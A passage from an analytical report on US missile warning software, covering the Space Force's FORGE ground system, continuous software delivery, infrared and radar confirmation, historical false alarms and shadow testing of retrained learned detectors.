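Neither account of the meeting mentions machine learning, so it is unclear whether the new edition will cover it. If it does, its writers will have to decide whether a network's weights count as source code or data, and what evidence the Safety Center would accept from auditors who cannot read the weights.

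## FORGE, software factories and continuous authority to operate

The Space Force has planned FORGE, its new missile warning ground system, around continuous delivery, which the Air Force bans for the software that matters most to the safety of nuclear weapons. FORGE will replace the SBIRS ground system and then keep changing as new missiles and sensors appear. Sodders's *Sense, Make Sense, Win* quotes FORGE's manager, Lieutenant Colonel Dan Groller, as saying that "by design we should never be done". The plan depends on automating software releases and on giving security approval to a way of working instead of to each version.

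### How a software factory works

A software factory is a team with a shared set of tools for turning code into running software. Its main tool is an automated pipeline. When an engineer submits a change, the pipeline builds the program, scans it for known security flaws, runs a set of tests and, if the program passes, installs it. SciTec develops its part of FORGE mainly at a software factory in Boulder, Colorado. An Air Force software factory called Rogue Blue, at Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska, supports Strategic Command, but the public announcements about FORGE do not mention Rogue Blue.

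Many pipelines pack each program into a container along with everything it needs to run. Engineers can then replace one container without rebuilding the rest of the system, and can keep the old one in case the new one fails. According to Space Operations Command, FORGE's processing software is packaged in containers.

For a learned detector, the pipeline could also run the retraining, replay a library of recorded launches through the new version and reject that version if it missed more launches than the certified baseline. Engineers might have the result within hours. But people would first have to collect the recordings, label them and choose the pass mark. If the library contained no launches of a new missile, a version that could not detect that missile would still pass.

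### Continuous authority to operate

An authority to operate traditionally rested on a security assessment at one point in time, so a major change to the software could require a new assessment. A continuous authority to operate lets a team release new versions without waiting for a security approval for each one. A February 2022 Pentagon memo requires the team to monitor its security controls continuously, be able to respond to cyberattacks in real time, and build its software through an approved type of pipeline that protects the code and its components from tampering. In 2024 the Pentagon added guidance on how to meet these requirements and how assessors should check them.

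All three conditions concern cyber risk, not the accuracy of a detector's warnings.

The Pentagon has since taken this approach further. In May 2025 it created the Software Fast Track, which speeds up the security approval of commercial software, and in September 2025 it announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Inside the Pentagon’s 2025 Cyber, Tech, Acquisition Reforms*. The construct replaces an older framework of checklists with automated monitoring throughout a system's life. Katie Arrington, then the acting chief information officer, questioned the value of having 18 people sign off that they had tested a project, and preferred to spend the money on continuous monitoring tools.

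For a detector, some of those signatures may be the only record that a person has examined the test results. Arrington was talking about cybersecurity, where a monitoring tool can often detect an intrusion soon after it happens. A crew has no comparable tool for launches the detector misses, and would have to learn of them from another sensor or an intelligence report.

Security officials also routinely accept known flaws. George Lamb, a Pentagon official, described how Iron Bank, a military repository of scanned containers, handles insecure software: "We don't stop it. We just put caveats around it." This can be sensible if the flaw is hard to exploit and the software is useful. A similar caveat on a detector, such as a note that it often misses dim missiles, would help only if the crew had another way to find them.

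A Pentagon-wide software instruction took effect on 8 September 2026. According to *DOW CIO Issues Instruction to Accelerate Mission Software* (Vance, 2026), it directs military organisations to treat their pipelines as critical infrastructure, with their own authorisation, monitoring and protection. Code written by AI must go through security testing and review. The instruction also links the pipelines to operational evaluation, which examines whether a system works for its users. This provision comes closest to providing the evidence a new detector needs, since the earlier reforms dealt mainly with security and purchasing, but its value will depend on what the evaluators test.

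The instruction also requires a software bill of materials, a list of every component in a program. For a learned detector, this list might include the code libraries but omit the recordings used to train it to recognize missiles. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) describes a fuller version for AI that would also record where the datasets came from and the training settings.

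Lugo and Davis, of Purdue University, took an imaginary AI programme and an imaginary ordinary software programme through the planning stage of the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's standard process for buying software. At each step they checked whether the programme office could tell from the rules what to do. The rules covered modular development and general cybersecurity well, but gave weak or no direction on managing training data, tracing a model's history, deciding when to retrain and dealing with declining performance. Supplementary guidance filled some of the gaps. Because the programmes were imaginary, the study cannot show how real offices cope. It also used documents collected in November 2025, before the new instruction, but Vance does not mention any rules for retraining in that instruction.

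### The parts of FORGE and who builds them

FORGE began with a $197 million contract to Raytheon in 2020 for a framework, the common platform on which data-processing programs run. According to Shephard Media's *Raytheon missile warning data processing system declared operational*, a company official compared it to a smartphone's operating system, for which anyone could write applications. Under this model, the detector is an application that engineers can replace without changing the platform.

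The whole system proved too complex to develop as one programme, so the Space Force restructured it in 2023. It now has four parts: the framework, the processing applications, command and control of the satellites, and relay stations that receive their data. Separating processing from satellite control should prevent a faulty detector update from interfering with steering a satellite, but it does not protect the people who receive the detector's reports from errors in them.

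SciTec won the work on the main processing applications in August 2022, after a 12-month prototype competition. In March 2023 it won a second competition, for software that handles data from particular sensors. On 24 April 2025 it also took over further development of the framework, under a $259 million agreement described in Space Systems Command's *USSF strengthens Missile Warning Mission with FORGE Enterprise OPIR solution effort award*. According to Breaking Defense's *Space Force FORGEing ahead with missile warning ground system* (2025), RTX, Raytheon's parent company, stressed that its own contract, which ran until August 2025, had not been terminated.

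SciTec therefore builds both the detector's software and the platform it runs on. This should make faults at the boundary between them easier to fix, but it also makes the Space Force more dependent on SciTec. The government owns the technical baseline, so it could in principle hire another company. To retrain a learned detector, the new company would also need the training data and labeling tools, and Space Systems Command does not say who owns them.

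BAE Systems is building the satellite control system. It received $151 million for the second phase, which is to produce a prototype ready for the next generation of warning satellites (Space Systems Command, *Space Force accelerates Missile Warning capabilities*). The existing SBIRS satellites will move to the same system, according to BAE Systems (2025).

### What has entered service

| Part of FORGE | Date | Status |
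|---|---|---|
| Framework | April 2024 | In use by the 11th Space Warning Squadron |
| Processing applications | 23 September 2025 | In use by the 11th Space Warning Squadron |
| Support for the 2nd Space Warning Squadron | Early 2027 | Planned |
| Satellite control | 2028 | Planned |

The two deliveries came about 17 months apart. In March 2025 Colonel Rob Davis, who oversaw the programme, had promised upgrades at least once a year and perhaps "a couple times a year" (DefenseScoop, *Space Force embraces incremental approach to fielding new missile warning ground segment*, 2025). In October 2025 SciTec promised four more major deliveries within 24 months, or one every six months on average. A year later the company, by then a subsidiary of Firefly Aerospace, added infrared data from geosynchronous satellites to FORGE (Griffith, *Firefly’s SciTec Strengthens Space Force Missile Warning With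 New GEO Sensor Data*, 2026). It is unclear whether the Space Force counts this as one of the four.

The 17-month gap between the two deliveries is much shorter than the 44-month average between major releases of the SBIRS ground software. But the first delivery provided the platform and the second added new processing software, so it does not show how quickly the Space Force can replace one version of a detector with the next. The Space Force has not published how long such a replacement takes. It may also install smaller updates between major deliveries without announcing them.

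The 11th squadron uses FORGE at a centre that provides awareness of theatre-level missile events and technical intelligence. According to Space Systems Command, the second delivery also put a workstation in an intelligence squadron. The 2nd squadron's round-the-clock mission, which Sodders calls "no-fail", moves to FORGE later. DefenseScoop reported in March 2025 that the framework was already operational at the 2nd squadron and several other units, but six months later Space Operations Command called the 11th squadron its first unit to employ FORGE. The command runs these squadrons, so its account is probably more accurate, although the other units may have had some access to the framework.

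Groller told Breaking Defense that FORGE would fully replace the older SBIRS software for strategic warning once the satellite control system was in service. Strategic warning therefore still relied on the older software in 2025. Starting with the 11th squadron is a form of staged fielding, because theatre commanders can accept more false reports than the President's advisers could. But a good record there would be little evidence of how well FORGE handles strategic missiles, which are rare. Even two years without a serious error would not replace Strategic Command's certification.

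Crews may also have to work with two generations of software at once. In its 2025 budget, the Space Force moved the money for a mobile version of FORGE to other priorities. If its mobile ground stations for SBIRS keep their older software while FORGE changes every few months, the fixed and mobile stations could interpret the same heat source differently. Crews would most likely discover this in a war, when they had to switch between them.

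FORGE's inputs are also changing. In 2025 it processed data from the Defense Support Program satellites, which the Space Force has since retired, as Albon reported. It will receive data from new satellites in several orbits, and each new sensor may require more training data. SciTec says its software has dramatically increased the system's sensitivity and can detect "more and stealthier threats sooner". Neither the company nor the Space Force has published the number of false tracks that came with the extra sensitivity.

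### What GAO found about schedules and testing

In 2023 GAO warned that key parts of FORGE might not be ready until after 2025. The Space Force now expects one of them, satellite control, in 2028. The first of the new satellites needs a ground system before then, so Lockheed Martin and the Space Force have been developing an interim system to control the satellite and process its data until FORGE replaces it. Two different sets of software will therefore process the satellite's data within a few years, and a detector tuned for one may not work as well in the other.

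GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, has no separate entry for FORGE but covers the satellites that will supply its data. Lockheed Martin completed the first satellite in January 2026, four months late. A crowded launch schedule had delayed its launch by seven months, to October 2026 at the earliest. Tests of the sensor's flight software had revealed many anomalies, and in response the subcontractor had hired more testers and worked around the clock. The subcontractor reported a cost overrun of about $340 million, which it blamed on complex software and engineering problems.

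The satellite programme describes its software development as agile and incremental, but GAO found that it had no plan to deliver the most useful capabilities first, which is the main purpose of that approach. The satellite received its authority to operate in October 2025, three months before it was complete, and that authority covers only cyber risk.

### The update at Cheyenne Mountain

Agile methods can work well in missile warning when the task is clear, as an earlier project shows. In June 2018 the Air Force installed software at Cheyenne Mountain that linked two strategic early-warning systems. Newell reports in *PEO Digital sharpens picture for Cheyenne Mountain Complex* that the whole upgrade took 18 months, including the ten months in which Raytheon built the software for $3.2 million. The programme office then sent the software to about 50 users around the world who needed it to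 read missile warning messages.

Raytheon saved time by shortening some operational checks, delivering a basic version and improving it afterwards. Newell does not say which checks Raytheon shortened or how many faults appeared later. The system contained about three million lines of code, and the false alarms of June 1980 had begun in equipment that only formatted and sent messages, so shortening the checks was not obviously safe. But Newell, who wrote for the Air Force, reports no failure, and the project met an urgent need faster than the SBIRS programme usually managed.

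The project's sustainment lead said its purpose was to make sure the computers could "read and display all messages they receive". Engineers could list every type of message, send each one through the system and compare the screen with the correct display. A launch detector can't be tested this way, because nobody can list every way a missile might look from space. The officer in charge said the update delivered "unambiguous" warning data, the word used in Strategic Command's certification standard, but the update changed only how reports were passed on and displayed.

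### Whether small, frequent changes are safer

Supporters of these methods argue that certification creates risk when it forces engineers to save up changes for a rare, large release. *Software Engineering for Continuous Delivery of Warfighting Capability* (2025), from the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, takes this view and urges programmes to replace large batches with small increments over many short cycles. In June 2026 GAO reported that major weapon programmes need more than 12 years on average to deliver even an initial capability, which it called "a recipe for delivering yesterday's solutions to tomorrow's threats".

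Small releases make faults easier to trace, though they may not reduce the total number. If a release contains 20 changes and the system begins to report launches that didn't happen, any of the 20 could be responsible, or any of the 190 pairs that might interact. If engineers release the changes one at a time and test after each, they can check the latest one first and remove it if necessary.

The Space Force's new ground system for GPS satellites shows how badly a large release can go. Officials approved several waivers so that the service could accept the system from Raytheon in July 2025. Integrated testing with the rest of GPS then revealed extensive problems, and the Space Force cancelled the system in April 2026. It will upgrade the old ground system instead, an option its own study had found much less risky. The failure is good evidence for improving a working system in steps, although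 officials also blamed poor engineering and the contractor's performance, and smaller releases would not necessarily have fixed either.

A small change can still be dangerous. If Skeel's account of the Patriot failure is right, a quick update that improved the clock in only some parts of the program caused the tracking error at Dhahran. Retraining makes the size of a change even harder to judge. Adding 50 recordings to a training set of 100,000 could alter every parameter in the model.

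A series of small updates can also hide a gradual decline. Suppose the certified baseline misses 0.5 percent of launches of older missiles, and each retraining raises that rate by 0.2 percentage points. In a test with 400 recorded launches of these missiles, the baseline would miss two on average and the next version 2.8. Testers could not tell that difference from chance, so they would probably approve the update. After ten updates, the detector would miss 2.5 percent, or ten of the 400. The pipeline should therefore compare each version with the last fully certified one as well as with its predecessor.

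Automation also makes it easy to try many versions, which raises the chance that a bad one passes by luck. If a version that is no better than the old one has a 5 percent chance of passing, and developers submit 20 of them, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent, assuming the results are independent. Testers could reduce this risk by limiting the number of attempts or by using new recordings for the final test.

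Commercial companies can risk frequent software releases partly because they soon find out when one fails. An online shop that breaks its payment page will see sales fall within minutes and can restore the old version. A missile warning crew would notice a flood of false tracks just as quickly, but it would not notice as quickly if the software missed a missile.

Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, defended faster delivery in November 2025 by saying that an "85% solution" in the hands of the armed forces today was infinitely better than a perfect one stuck in testing. This is a fair argument when troops would otherwise have nothing. Warning crews already have a certified detector, so an unfinished replacement needs to outperform it. They could keep the certified version for strategic warning and give the new one to analysts who can tolerate its mistakes.

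Frequent releases would still help keep training data fresh, but the time spent on testing limits the gain. In the SBIRS example, with nine months of testing and 44 months between releases, the newest recording was 53 months old when the next version arrived. It would be 26 months old at FORGE's interval of 17 months, and 15 at SciTec's promised pace of six months. Even monthly releases would reduce the age only to ten months, and the testers would have about nine versions to examine at once.

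Beyond that point, only shorter tests would help. Pipelines can shorten some of them, since they can replay years of recordings in a night if the programme buys enough computers. They can't do much to shorten trials on live data, which depend on how often other countries launch missiles, or the time Strategic Command needs to judge the results. If the trial and final decision took as long as GEO-1's, a retrained detector would still need about five months to enter strategic service, even if the pipeline could build, scan and install it in an afternoon.

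## Confirming an attack with both infrared and radar

A retrained detector could enter service with less testing if another sensor reliably caught its mistakes. US missile warning has a rule, called dual phenomenology, that two sensors relying on different physics should both detect an attack before anyone treats it as confirmed. Infrared satellites detect heat and radars detect reflections of their own radio waves, so they are prone to different errors. *Nuclear Near Miss*, from Johnson's Russia List, says that in 1960 a US early-warning radar reported the rising moon as a Soviet missile. In infrared, the moon does not resemble rocket exhaust.

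### How long confirmation takes

For a land-based missile that takes thirty minutes to reach the United States, the sequence is roughly this:

| Minutes after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the exhaust |
| 4 | The warning crew's assessment is due |
| 15 | Radars detect the missile |
| 28 | Last moment to launch US land-based missiles |
| 30 | Impact |

For the four-minute entry, the crew's time is assumed to start with the infrared report. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, said that crews had three minutes to assess an alarm. In "the two scariest episodes", the crews took eight minutes and were fired, according to a passage quoted in the Arms Control Association's *The 1970s ICBM ‘Window of Vulnerability’ Still Lingers*. A crew that kept to three minutes would have to judge an infrared report before any radar data could support or contradict it.

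A President who waited for radar would have at most 13 minutes to decide whether to launch the land-based missiles, compared with 27 if acting on the infrared report alone. *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Hruby and Miller, 2021) gives a similar figure, about 15 minutes, for an attack with intercontinental missiles.

Radar is slower because its beam travels in a nearly straight line and the Earth curves away beneath it. A radar at sea level can detect an object at height h only within a ground distance of R × arccos(R/(R + h)), where R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 kilometres. That distance is about 1,600 kilometres for a missile at a height of 200 kilometres and 3,400 kilometres for one at 1,000 kilometres. The United States therefore put radars in Greenland and England, closer to the missiles' path.

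During the first half of a missile's flight, the lack of a radar track is no evidence against an attack, because the missile would still be below the radar's horizon. Infrared satellite data can expose a false report much sooner, as it did when officers checked the direct feeds in November 1979. Infrared can therefore be used to check radar quickly, but a retrained launch detector would run on infrared data, which radar can't check until later in the flight.

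### The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983

The Soviet Union formally accepted its first infrared warning satellites, called Oko ("eye"), in December 1982. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes in detail a false alarm they caused nine months later. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a computer at the satellites' control centre south of Moscow reported a missile launch from the United States. Within a few minutes it had reported several more, enough to trigger a "missile attack" warning. The warning went automatically to the next command centre and apparently on to the General Staff.

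The crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong. But operators could also look at the satellite's pictures, which showed no launch. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported the alarm as false.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) reconstructed the probable cause in *False alarm, nuclear danger*. The satellites viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, past the edge of the Earth, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. The designers also expected the long path through the atmosphere to absorb reflected sunlight. That night the satellite Cosmos 1382, Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and the sun lined up. High clouds over the base probably reflected sunlight toward the satellite, and there was little air above them to absorb it. Different clouds would have reflected the sunlight in turn, which would explain why the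 computer reported five launches.

The clouds are a guess, but an official commission reportedly also concluded that the software had processed the signal incorrectly in difficult lighting.

Ordinary testing could easily miss such a fault. The alignment occurs near the equinox, and a two-month trial like the one for GEO-1, started on a random date, would have only about a one-in-six chance of including a particular day of the year. The Soviet designers' earlier experience may not have helped much either. A 2002 history by Podvig shows that until early 1981 the satellites flew about 30 degrees further west, where they most likely monitored test launches from California. Engineers therefore had only about two and a half years of data on the background over the operational missile fields.

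Petrov doubted the alarm for several reasons. The system was new, and he believed that the United States would start a war with far more than five missiles. The ground radars also showed nothing, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. Podvig argues that for Russia radar warning comes too late to be a useful check on satellites, but Washington Monthly's *Russia's Antiquated Nuclear Warning System Jeopardizes Us All* (2022) cites the 1983 incident against this view. The radars did eventually support Petrov's judgement, but in the first few minutes they would have shown nothing even if the missiles had been real, so the visual check was more useful at that stage.

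Analysts similarly disagree about how much time the satellites gave Soviet leaders. Forden and colleagues write that radar gave them up to 15 minutes and that the satellites were meant to extend this to perhaps 30. Podvig now argues that the satellites did not lengthen decision time, because the Soviet Union had no radars close to the American launch sites. Both can be right, because the satellites could double the time for leaders willing to act on infrared alone but added none for leaders who insisted on radar confirmation.

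Podvig thinks people exaggerate the danger of the 1983 alarm. Soviet leaders planned to wait for nuclear explosions on their own territory before ordering a launch. On a warning alone, they would at most have issued a preliminary command, which made it possible to transmit a launch order later. The explosions would have given them a third, unmistakable confirmation of an attack, after infrared and radar. The United States keeps the option of launching its land-based missiles before any warhead lands, and Russia's published doctrine has mentioned a similar option since 2020. Neither country can therefore rely on that check now.

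After the alarm, programmers rewrote the software to filter out reflections. In May 1984 a satellite in geostationary orbit, which stays above one point on the equator, began watching the same missile fields from another direction. Forden and colleagues see the satellite as a response to the alarm. But it also made up for the failures of other satellites, and eight months is a short time to plan and launch one, so the Soviet Union may have intended to launch it anyway.

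The second satellite was probably the safer remedy. A software filter that rejects reflections might also reject a real missile launched when the sun is in the same position. A second viewing angle reduces the risk of false alarms without making the detector less sensitive.

In 1983, Petrov had doubts about Oko, which was new and whose mistakes were unfamiliar. A crew that had trusted a detector for ten years would probably trust a retrained version too, even though its mistakes might be just as unfamiliar.

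### Whether both sensors cover the same threat

A second sensor can confirm or contradict a report only if it covers the same area. In January 1978, the commander of a Soviet radar site in the Far East ran the computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official. The simulated attack from China reached the General Staff as a real warning, which officers called off about seven minutes before the projected impact. They could not have used Oko to check the report, even when it was fully working, because it watched only American missile bases.

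The same gap in satellite coverage mattered on 25 January 1995, when a Russian radar detected a Norwegian research rocket whose flight resembled that of a Trident missile from an American submarine. Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, is fairly confident that the satellites reassured Russian leaders by showing no massive launch from the United States. But the satellites could not detect submarine launches, so the IEEE Spectrum article that Forden wrote with Podvig and Postol concludes that Russia could not reliably rule out the Trident attack suggested by the radar report.

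SI 534-16, Strategic Command's 2011 instruction, defines warning coverage as the ability to detect launches of land-based and submarine-launched missiles with both kinds of sensor. It relies on separate ratings for infrared and radar, according to Hayes. Green means a system covers at least 75 percent of the threat area, yellow means 25 to 74.9 percent, and red means less than 25 percent. Two green ratings do not guarantee that both systems cover the same 75 percent, because two systems that each cover 75 percent might overlap on only 50 percent of the threat area.

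The ratings measure the area covered, not how well the system detects particular missiles. Infrared could be rated green even if the detector missed a third of the launches of a new type. For some regions, the theatre warning system has a better measure, based on whether the satellites can detect the faintest missile expected there. A similar rating for strategic missiles would show commanders that a detector was out of date, but only if someone knew how bright the new missile was.

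For a green rating, the theatre system also requires two satellites to watch the whole region from different angles. This would help identify a reflection like the one in 1983. But both satellites use infrared, so both would have more trouble detecting a missile with a dim plume.

### The arithmetic of two sensors

Suppose, for illustration, that the infrared and radar sensors each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm on any given day, and that their false alarms are independent. The chance that both give a false alarm on the same day is 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 100 million. Each sensor would give a false alarm about once in 27 years, but both would do so on the same day only about once in 270,000 years.

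Suppose that 1 percent of the infrared false alarms have a cause that also produces a false alarm on radar. The chance of a joint false alarm is then about 1/10,000 × 1/100, or 1 in a million, which is a hundred times higher than if the false alarms were independent. The shared cause might be a simulated attack that leaks into both data streams or a fault in a common clock. Joint false alarms could also occur if an infrared report directed the radar to search an area with greater sensitivity, because a false report would then make the radar more likely to pick up clutter that seemed to confirm it.

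A bad update has little effect on the total rate of confirmed false alarms. Suppose retraining makes infrared false alarms a hundred times more common, so that they happen on 1 day in 100, and all the extra ones come from gas flares that radar does not detect. The chance that one coincides with an unrelated radar false alarm on a given day is 1/100 × 1/10,000, or 1 in a million. Adding the shared causes brings the total to about 2 in a million, double the rate before the update. Crews would still have to deal with three or four infrared false alarms a year, and might start to ignore real alarms.

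Confirmation does much less to prevent missed attacks than to prevent false alarms. If each sensor detects 99 percent of launches, both detect 0.99 × 0.99, or 98 percent. If the infrared detector falls to 90 percent on a new missile, joint detection falls to 0.90 × 0.99, or 89 percent, and the share of launches that go unconfirmed rises from 2 to 11 percent. Even a perfect radar could not raise joint detection above 90 percent, because it can't supply the missing infrared report.

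Dual phenomenology, the requirement that both infrared and radar confirm an attack, protects well against false alarms caused by a bad software update but poorly against missed attacks when a detector is out of date. The requirement makes updates safer, but the software needs them just as much.

### When only one sensor raises the alarm

Supporters of the present system could reply that people don't wait for both sensors before paying attention, because a single report is enough for duty officers to hold a conference. If infrared and radar misses were independent, both sensors would miss the new missile in only 1 launch in 1,000 (0.10 × 0.01).

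Using both infrared and radar makes it less likely that an attack would go completely unnoticed. But if the infrared satellites miss a launch, the booster will have burned out before radar detects the missile, so the satellites can no longer confirm the radar report. Leaders would have 13 minutes to decide whether to trust radar alone, knowing that the usual confirmation was missing.

They could let either sensor confirm an attack, but they would then lose the protection against false alarms that comes from requiring both. With the earlier figures, the daily chance of a false confirmation would be about 2 in 10,000, rising to about 1 in 100 after the bad update.

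Engineers could recover some missed launches by storing the infrared data. When radar found a track, software could trace it back to the likely launch point and search the recordings of that area with a lower detection threshold. In the earlier example of a missile with a dimmer plume, a lower threshold caught nearly all the launches but caused fifty times as many false alarms. That would be far too many across the whole Earth, but might be acceptable when searching a few minutes of recordings of a small area.

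Large attacks are easier to detect than small ones, but not by as much as they would be if a detector missed each missile independently. With an independent 10 percent chance of missing each missile, it would miss all of a group of ten only once in 10 billion attacks. But a detector that missed one missile would probably miss others of the same type launched in the same weather. An outdated detector might report only five missiles out of a hundred, and an officer who reasoned as Petrov did would then dismiss a real attack as too small to be plausible.

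### A missile that weakens both sensors

A hypersonic glide vehicle, which a rocket boosts to high speed before it glides through the upper atmosphere, could make both sensors less effective. Hruby and Miller note that ground radars detect hypersonic weapons later in flight than ballistic missiles, and that the hypersonic weapons' manoeuvres make the target hard to identify. By the horizon formula above, a radar could detect a vehicle gliding 50 kilometres up only when it was within about 800 kilometres of the radar. At five kilometres per second, the vehicle would cross that distance in less than three minutes.

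Some experts believe existing infrared satellites could track the hot vehicle as it glides, but Hruby and Miller report a widespread view that tracking the whole flight will require more sensors in space. If the booster had an unfamiliar plume, the infrared detector might also miss the launch.

Suppose infrared detects 90 percent of these weapons and radar 80 percent. The result depends on whether the sensors miss the same launches:

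| Missile | Both sensors detect it | At least one detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Old type | 98% | 99.99% |
| New type, infrared weaker | 89% | 99.9% |
| New type, both weaker, misses independent | 72% | 98% |
| New type, both weaker, misses coincide | 80% | 90% |

In the last row, radar misses every weapon that infrared misses, and 10 percent of weapons arrive without any warning. The share of weapons that both sensors detect is higher than in the row above, so a test that counted only confirmed launches would make the more dangerous situation look better.

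Retraining both detectors could give them a new shared weakness. There is little real data on hypersonic flights, so Hruby and Miller expect developers to need artificial data based on design information and models of flight. If the infrared and radar teams relied on the same mistaken intelligence about a weapon, both detectors might pass their tests but fail against the real weapon. Two independent simulations would cost more but reduce this risk.

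Hruby and Miller also suggest that for hypersonic weapons, two different kinds of space sensor could replace infrared and radar. Operators would then not have to wait for the weapon to rise above a radar's horizon. But the space sensors might share satellites, relay stations and processing software. If the share of false alarms with a common cause rose from 1 to 10 percent, joint false alarms would become ten times as common, at about 1 in 100,000.

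### Which software to certify most strictly

The software that combines the reports needs the strictest protection against false alarms, because no second sensor can catch its mistakes. Suppose it had a 1 in 100,000 chance each day of announcing a confirmed attack by mistake. That is ten times the chance of both sensors giving a false alarm together, so improving the sensors would hardly reduce the total chance of a false alarm.

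The false alarms of June 1980 arose after the sensors had correctly detected nothing. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out that operators still gave a lot of weight to the random numbers on their screens, even though they had the satellite and radar data. The article imagines an AI-generated assessment in place of those numbers. A call to NORAD might not settle whether to trust the assessment if nobody there knew how the computer had produced it.

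A learned program for combining reports could also make an outdated detector more dangerous. If radar tracks without an infrared match were nearly always false in its training data, the program would learn to ignore them, even when the radar had correctly detected a new missile that the infrared detector missed. A few readable rules that compare the time, place and direction of the two reports would be easier to certify. Commanders should also be able to see each sensor's report separately.

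Testers should concentrate on misses when they test each detector. They could accept somewhat more false alarms from a detector that radar can check, much as the Air Force's weapon software manual allows lighter checks for independent navigation sources. But this would be unsafe if leaders began to act before radar confirmed the attack. Hruby and Miller describe a possible case in which the system sends an alert on infrared alone because other satellites have already seen preparations at the launch site. The infrared detector would then need to be as reliable as if there were no radar.

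Testers also need evidence that the two sensors fail independently. They could take past infrared false alarms and check the radar data from the same times. Waiting for joint false alarms would take too long, since these would come thousands of years apart even if the sensors shared some causes of failure. If testers examined 300 infrared false alarms and found none with a cause that also affected radar, they could be 95 percent confident that the true share of such cases was below about 1 percent. The Space Force should have enough cases to examine, since its satellites produce thousands of false tracks a month, but the few that an experienced crew mistakes for real missiles may have different causes from the rest.

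They would have to repeat at least part of this work after each retraining, because the new version may give false alarms for different reasons. They should also rerun the tests of the combining software, even if nobody has changed it, since it would receive different reports.

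## Running a new detector beside the certified one

Testers can't learn everything about a retrained detector from recordings, because live data contain clouds, sensor faults and missiles that no archive includes. In shadow running, the new version processes the same live data as the certified baseline, but nobody who might act on a warning receives the new version's output. Testers get evidence from real operation without the risk of a false warning from the new version. They can often learn within months which of the two versions is better, but would need decades to show that the new version's errors are as rare as strategic warning requires.

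### How shadow running works

Engineers first copy the sensor data where it enters the certified detector, so that both versions receive the same input. The copy should travel over a one-way link to separate computers, so that a crash in the new version cannot slow down the old one. SBIRS has two fixed ground sites that often run in parallel, one as the prime site and one as the backup, according to the 2011 instruction that Hayes summarised. The backup site is a poor place for the new version, because crews need approved software there in case the prime site fails, and both sites can release reports.

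The next step is to block the new version's output. The safest way is to leave out the connection to the warning network, because a setting that suppresses reports can fail. In March 1980, simulated data went to NORAD as real because one switch was in the wrong position. The duty crew should not see the new version's results either, since the results might influence what the crew reports.

A program then matches the two versions' reports by time and place. It logs every difference, such as a launch that only one version reported, a different missile type or a slower report, and saves the raw data. If the versions disagreed on 5 percent of the roughly 6,500 potential missile events that the Space Force tracks each month, analysts would have to judge 325 cases a month. At 20 minutes each, that would take about 108 hours, which one person could do.

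Analysts should review the cases where the two versions disagree without knowing which version gave which answer. They can check these cases against radar tracks, other satellites, intelligence reports and public notices of launches. They also need to examine a sample of cases where the versions agree, because two versions trained on mostly the same data will share many mistakes. If both miss a launch, the log contains no entry for it, so testers can learn of it only from another source.

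Disagreements between the two versions can quickly show which is better. Suppose that over several months the new version detects 12 launches that the old one misses, while the old one detects two that the new one misses. If the versions were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the chance of a result at least this favourable to the new version would be only 0.6 percent. The comparison is fair even if the launches were unusually easy or hard to detect, because both versions were tested on the same launches.

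A replacement can be better on average and still be unsafe. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers replacing an alarm system that alerts a human operator. It concludes that the risk would be relatively easy to assess only if the new model mimicked the old one almost perfectly. Engineers retrain a missile detector to make it behave differently, so someone has to examine the differences one by one.

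Before the trial starts, Strategic Command should set the rules for promoting the new version. The rules could require that the trial collect a full year of data, that the new version detect every launch the old version detected, and that it add no false report that an experienced crew would have released. They should also cover what happens if there are too few launches to judge.

*ANALYSIS OF USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) describes a procedure the command already has for a similar problem with nuclear weapons. Each year the armed services must test enough weapons to detect a specified decline in reliability from the previous year. If they can't, they must request a waiver that states the risk, the smallest decline they could still detect, and how they will reduce the risk. Testers with data from only a few launches of a new missile could provide the same information about a detector.

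After promotion, the two versions should swap places, with the old one now running in shadow mode. Engineers can then keep comparing them, and crews can return to the old version within minutes. The rollback rule should be as specific as the promotion rule. For example, a crew might switch back after one false report to NORAD, or after the new version misses a launch that the old one detects. Commanders should know that the old version would still be bad at detecting the missile that made the update necessary.

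### Russia's experimental combat duty

Russia puts new early-warning radars on "experimental combat duty" before full combat duty. The first of its Voronezh radars, at Lekhtusi near St Petersburg, began initial tests in December 2005 and experimental duty in December 2006. The military accepted it for service in December 2009, but it did not start full combat duty until 11 February 2012, more than five years after the experimental stage began. A Voronezh radar at Armavir, in southern Russia, was working in a limited way by February 2009 and began combat duty in 2013.

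Later copies seem to have gone faster, as with the SBIRS satellites. The Moscow Times' *Russia Revamps Missile Defense Shield With 3 New Radars* (2017) reports that Russia deployed radars in the Krasnoyarsk, Altai and Orenburg regions in 2017 and declared all three battle ready that December. Some of their trials may have started before 2017.

Official announcements are a poor guide to when a trial ended. In November 2011 the Voronezh radar in Kaliningrad went on combat duty in a ceremony with President Medvedev, after a trial that lasted almost all year without a breakdown, according to the Polish trade publication Altair's *Operacyjny Woroneż-DM pod Kaliningradem* (2011). But the radar could not yet work at full capacity. In mid-2014 it reportedly began experimental combat duty, with full readiness expected that autumn.

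Experimental combat duty probably goes beyond pure shadow running. According to DefenceTalk, engineers had already set up the Lekhtusi radar's data exchange when its trial started. The radar also filled a gap in north-western coverage left when Russia lost its station at Skrunda, Latvia, seven years earlier. Commanders had no other radar covering that sector, so they had good reason to look at its data even if they did not fully trust it.

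The gap also meant the testers had no older radar in the same sector to compare with the new one. Engineers who retrain a detector can compare it with the certified baseline, because both receive the same data. Russia has not published how many false alarms or missed launches there were in its trials, or what a radar has to achieve to pass.

### What a trial without errors proves

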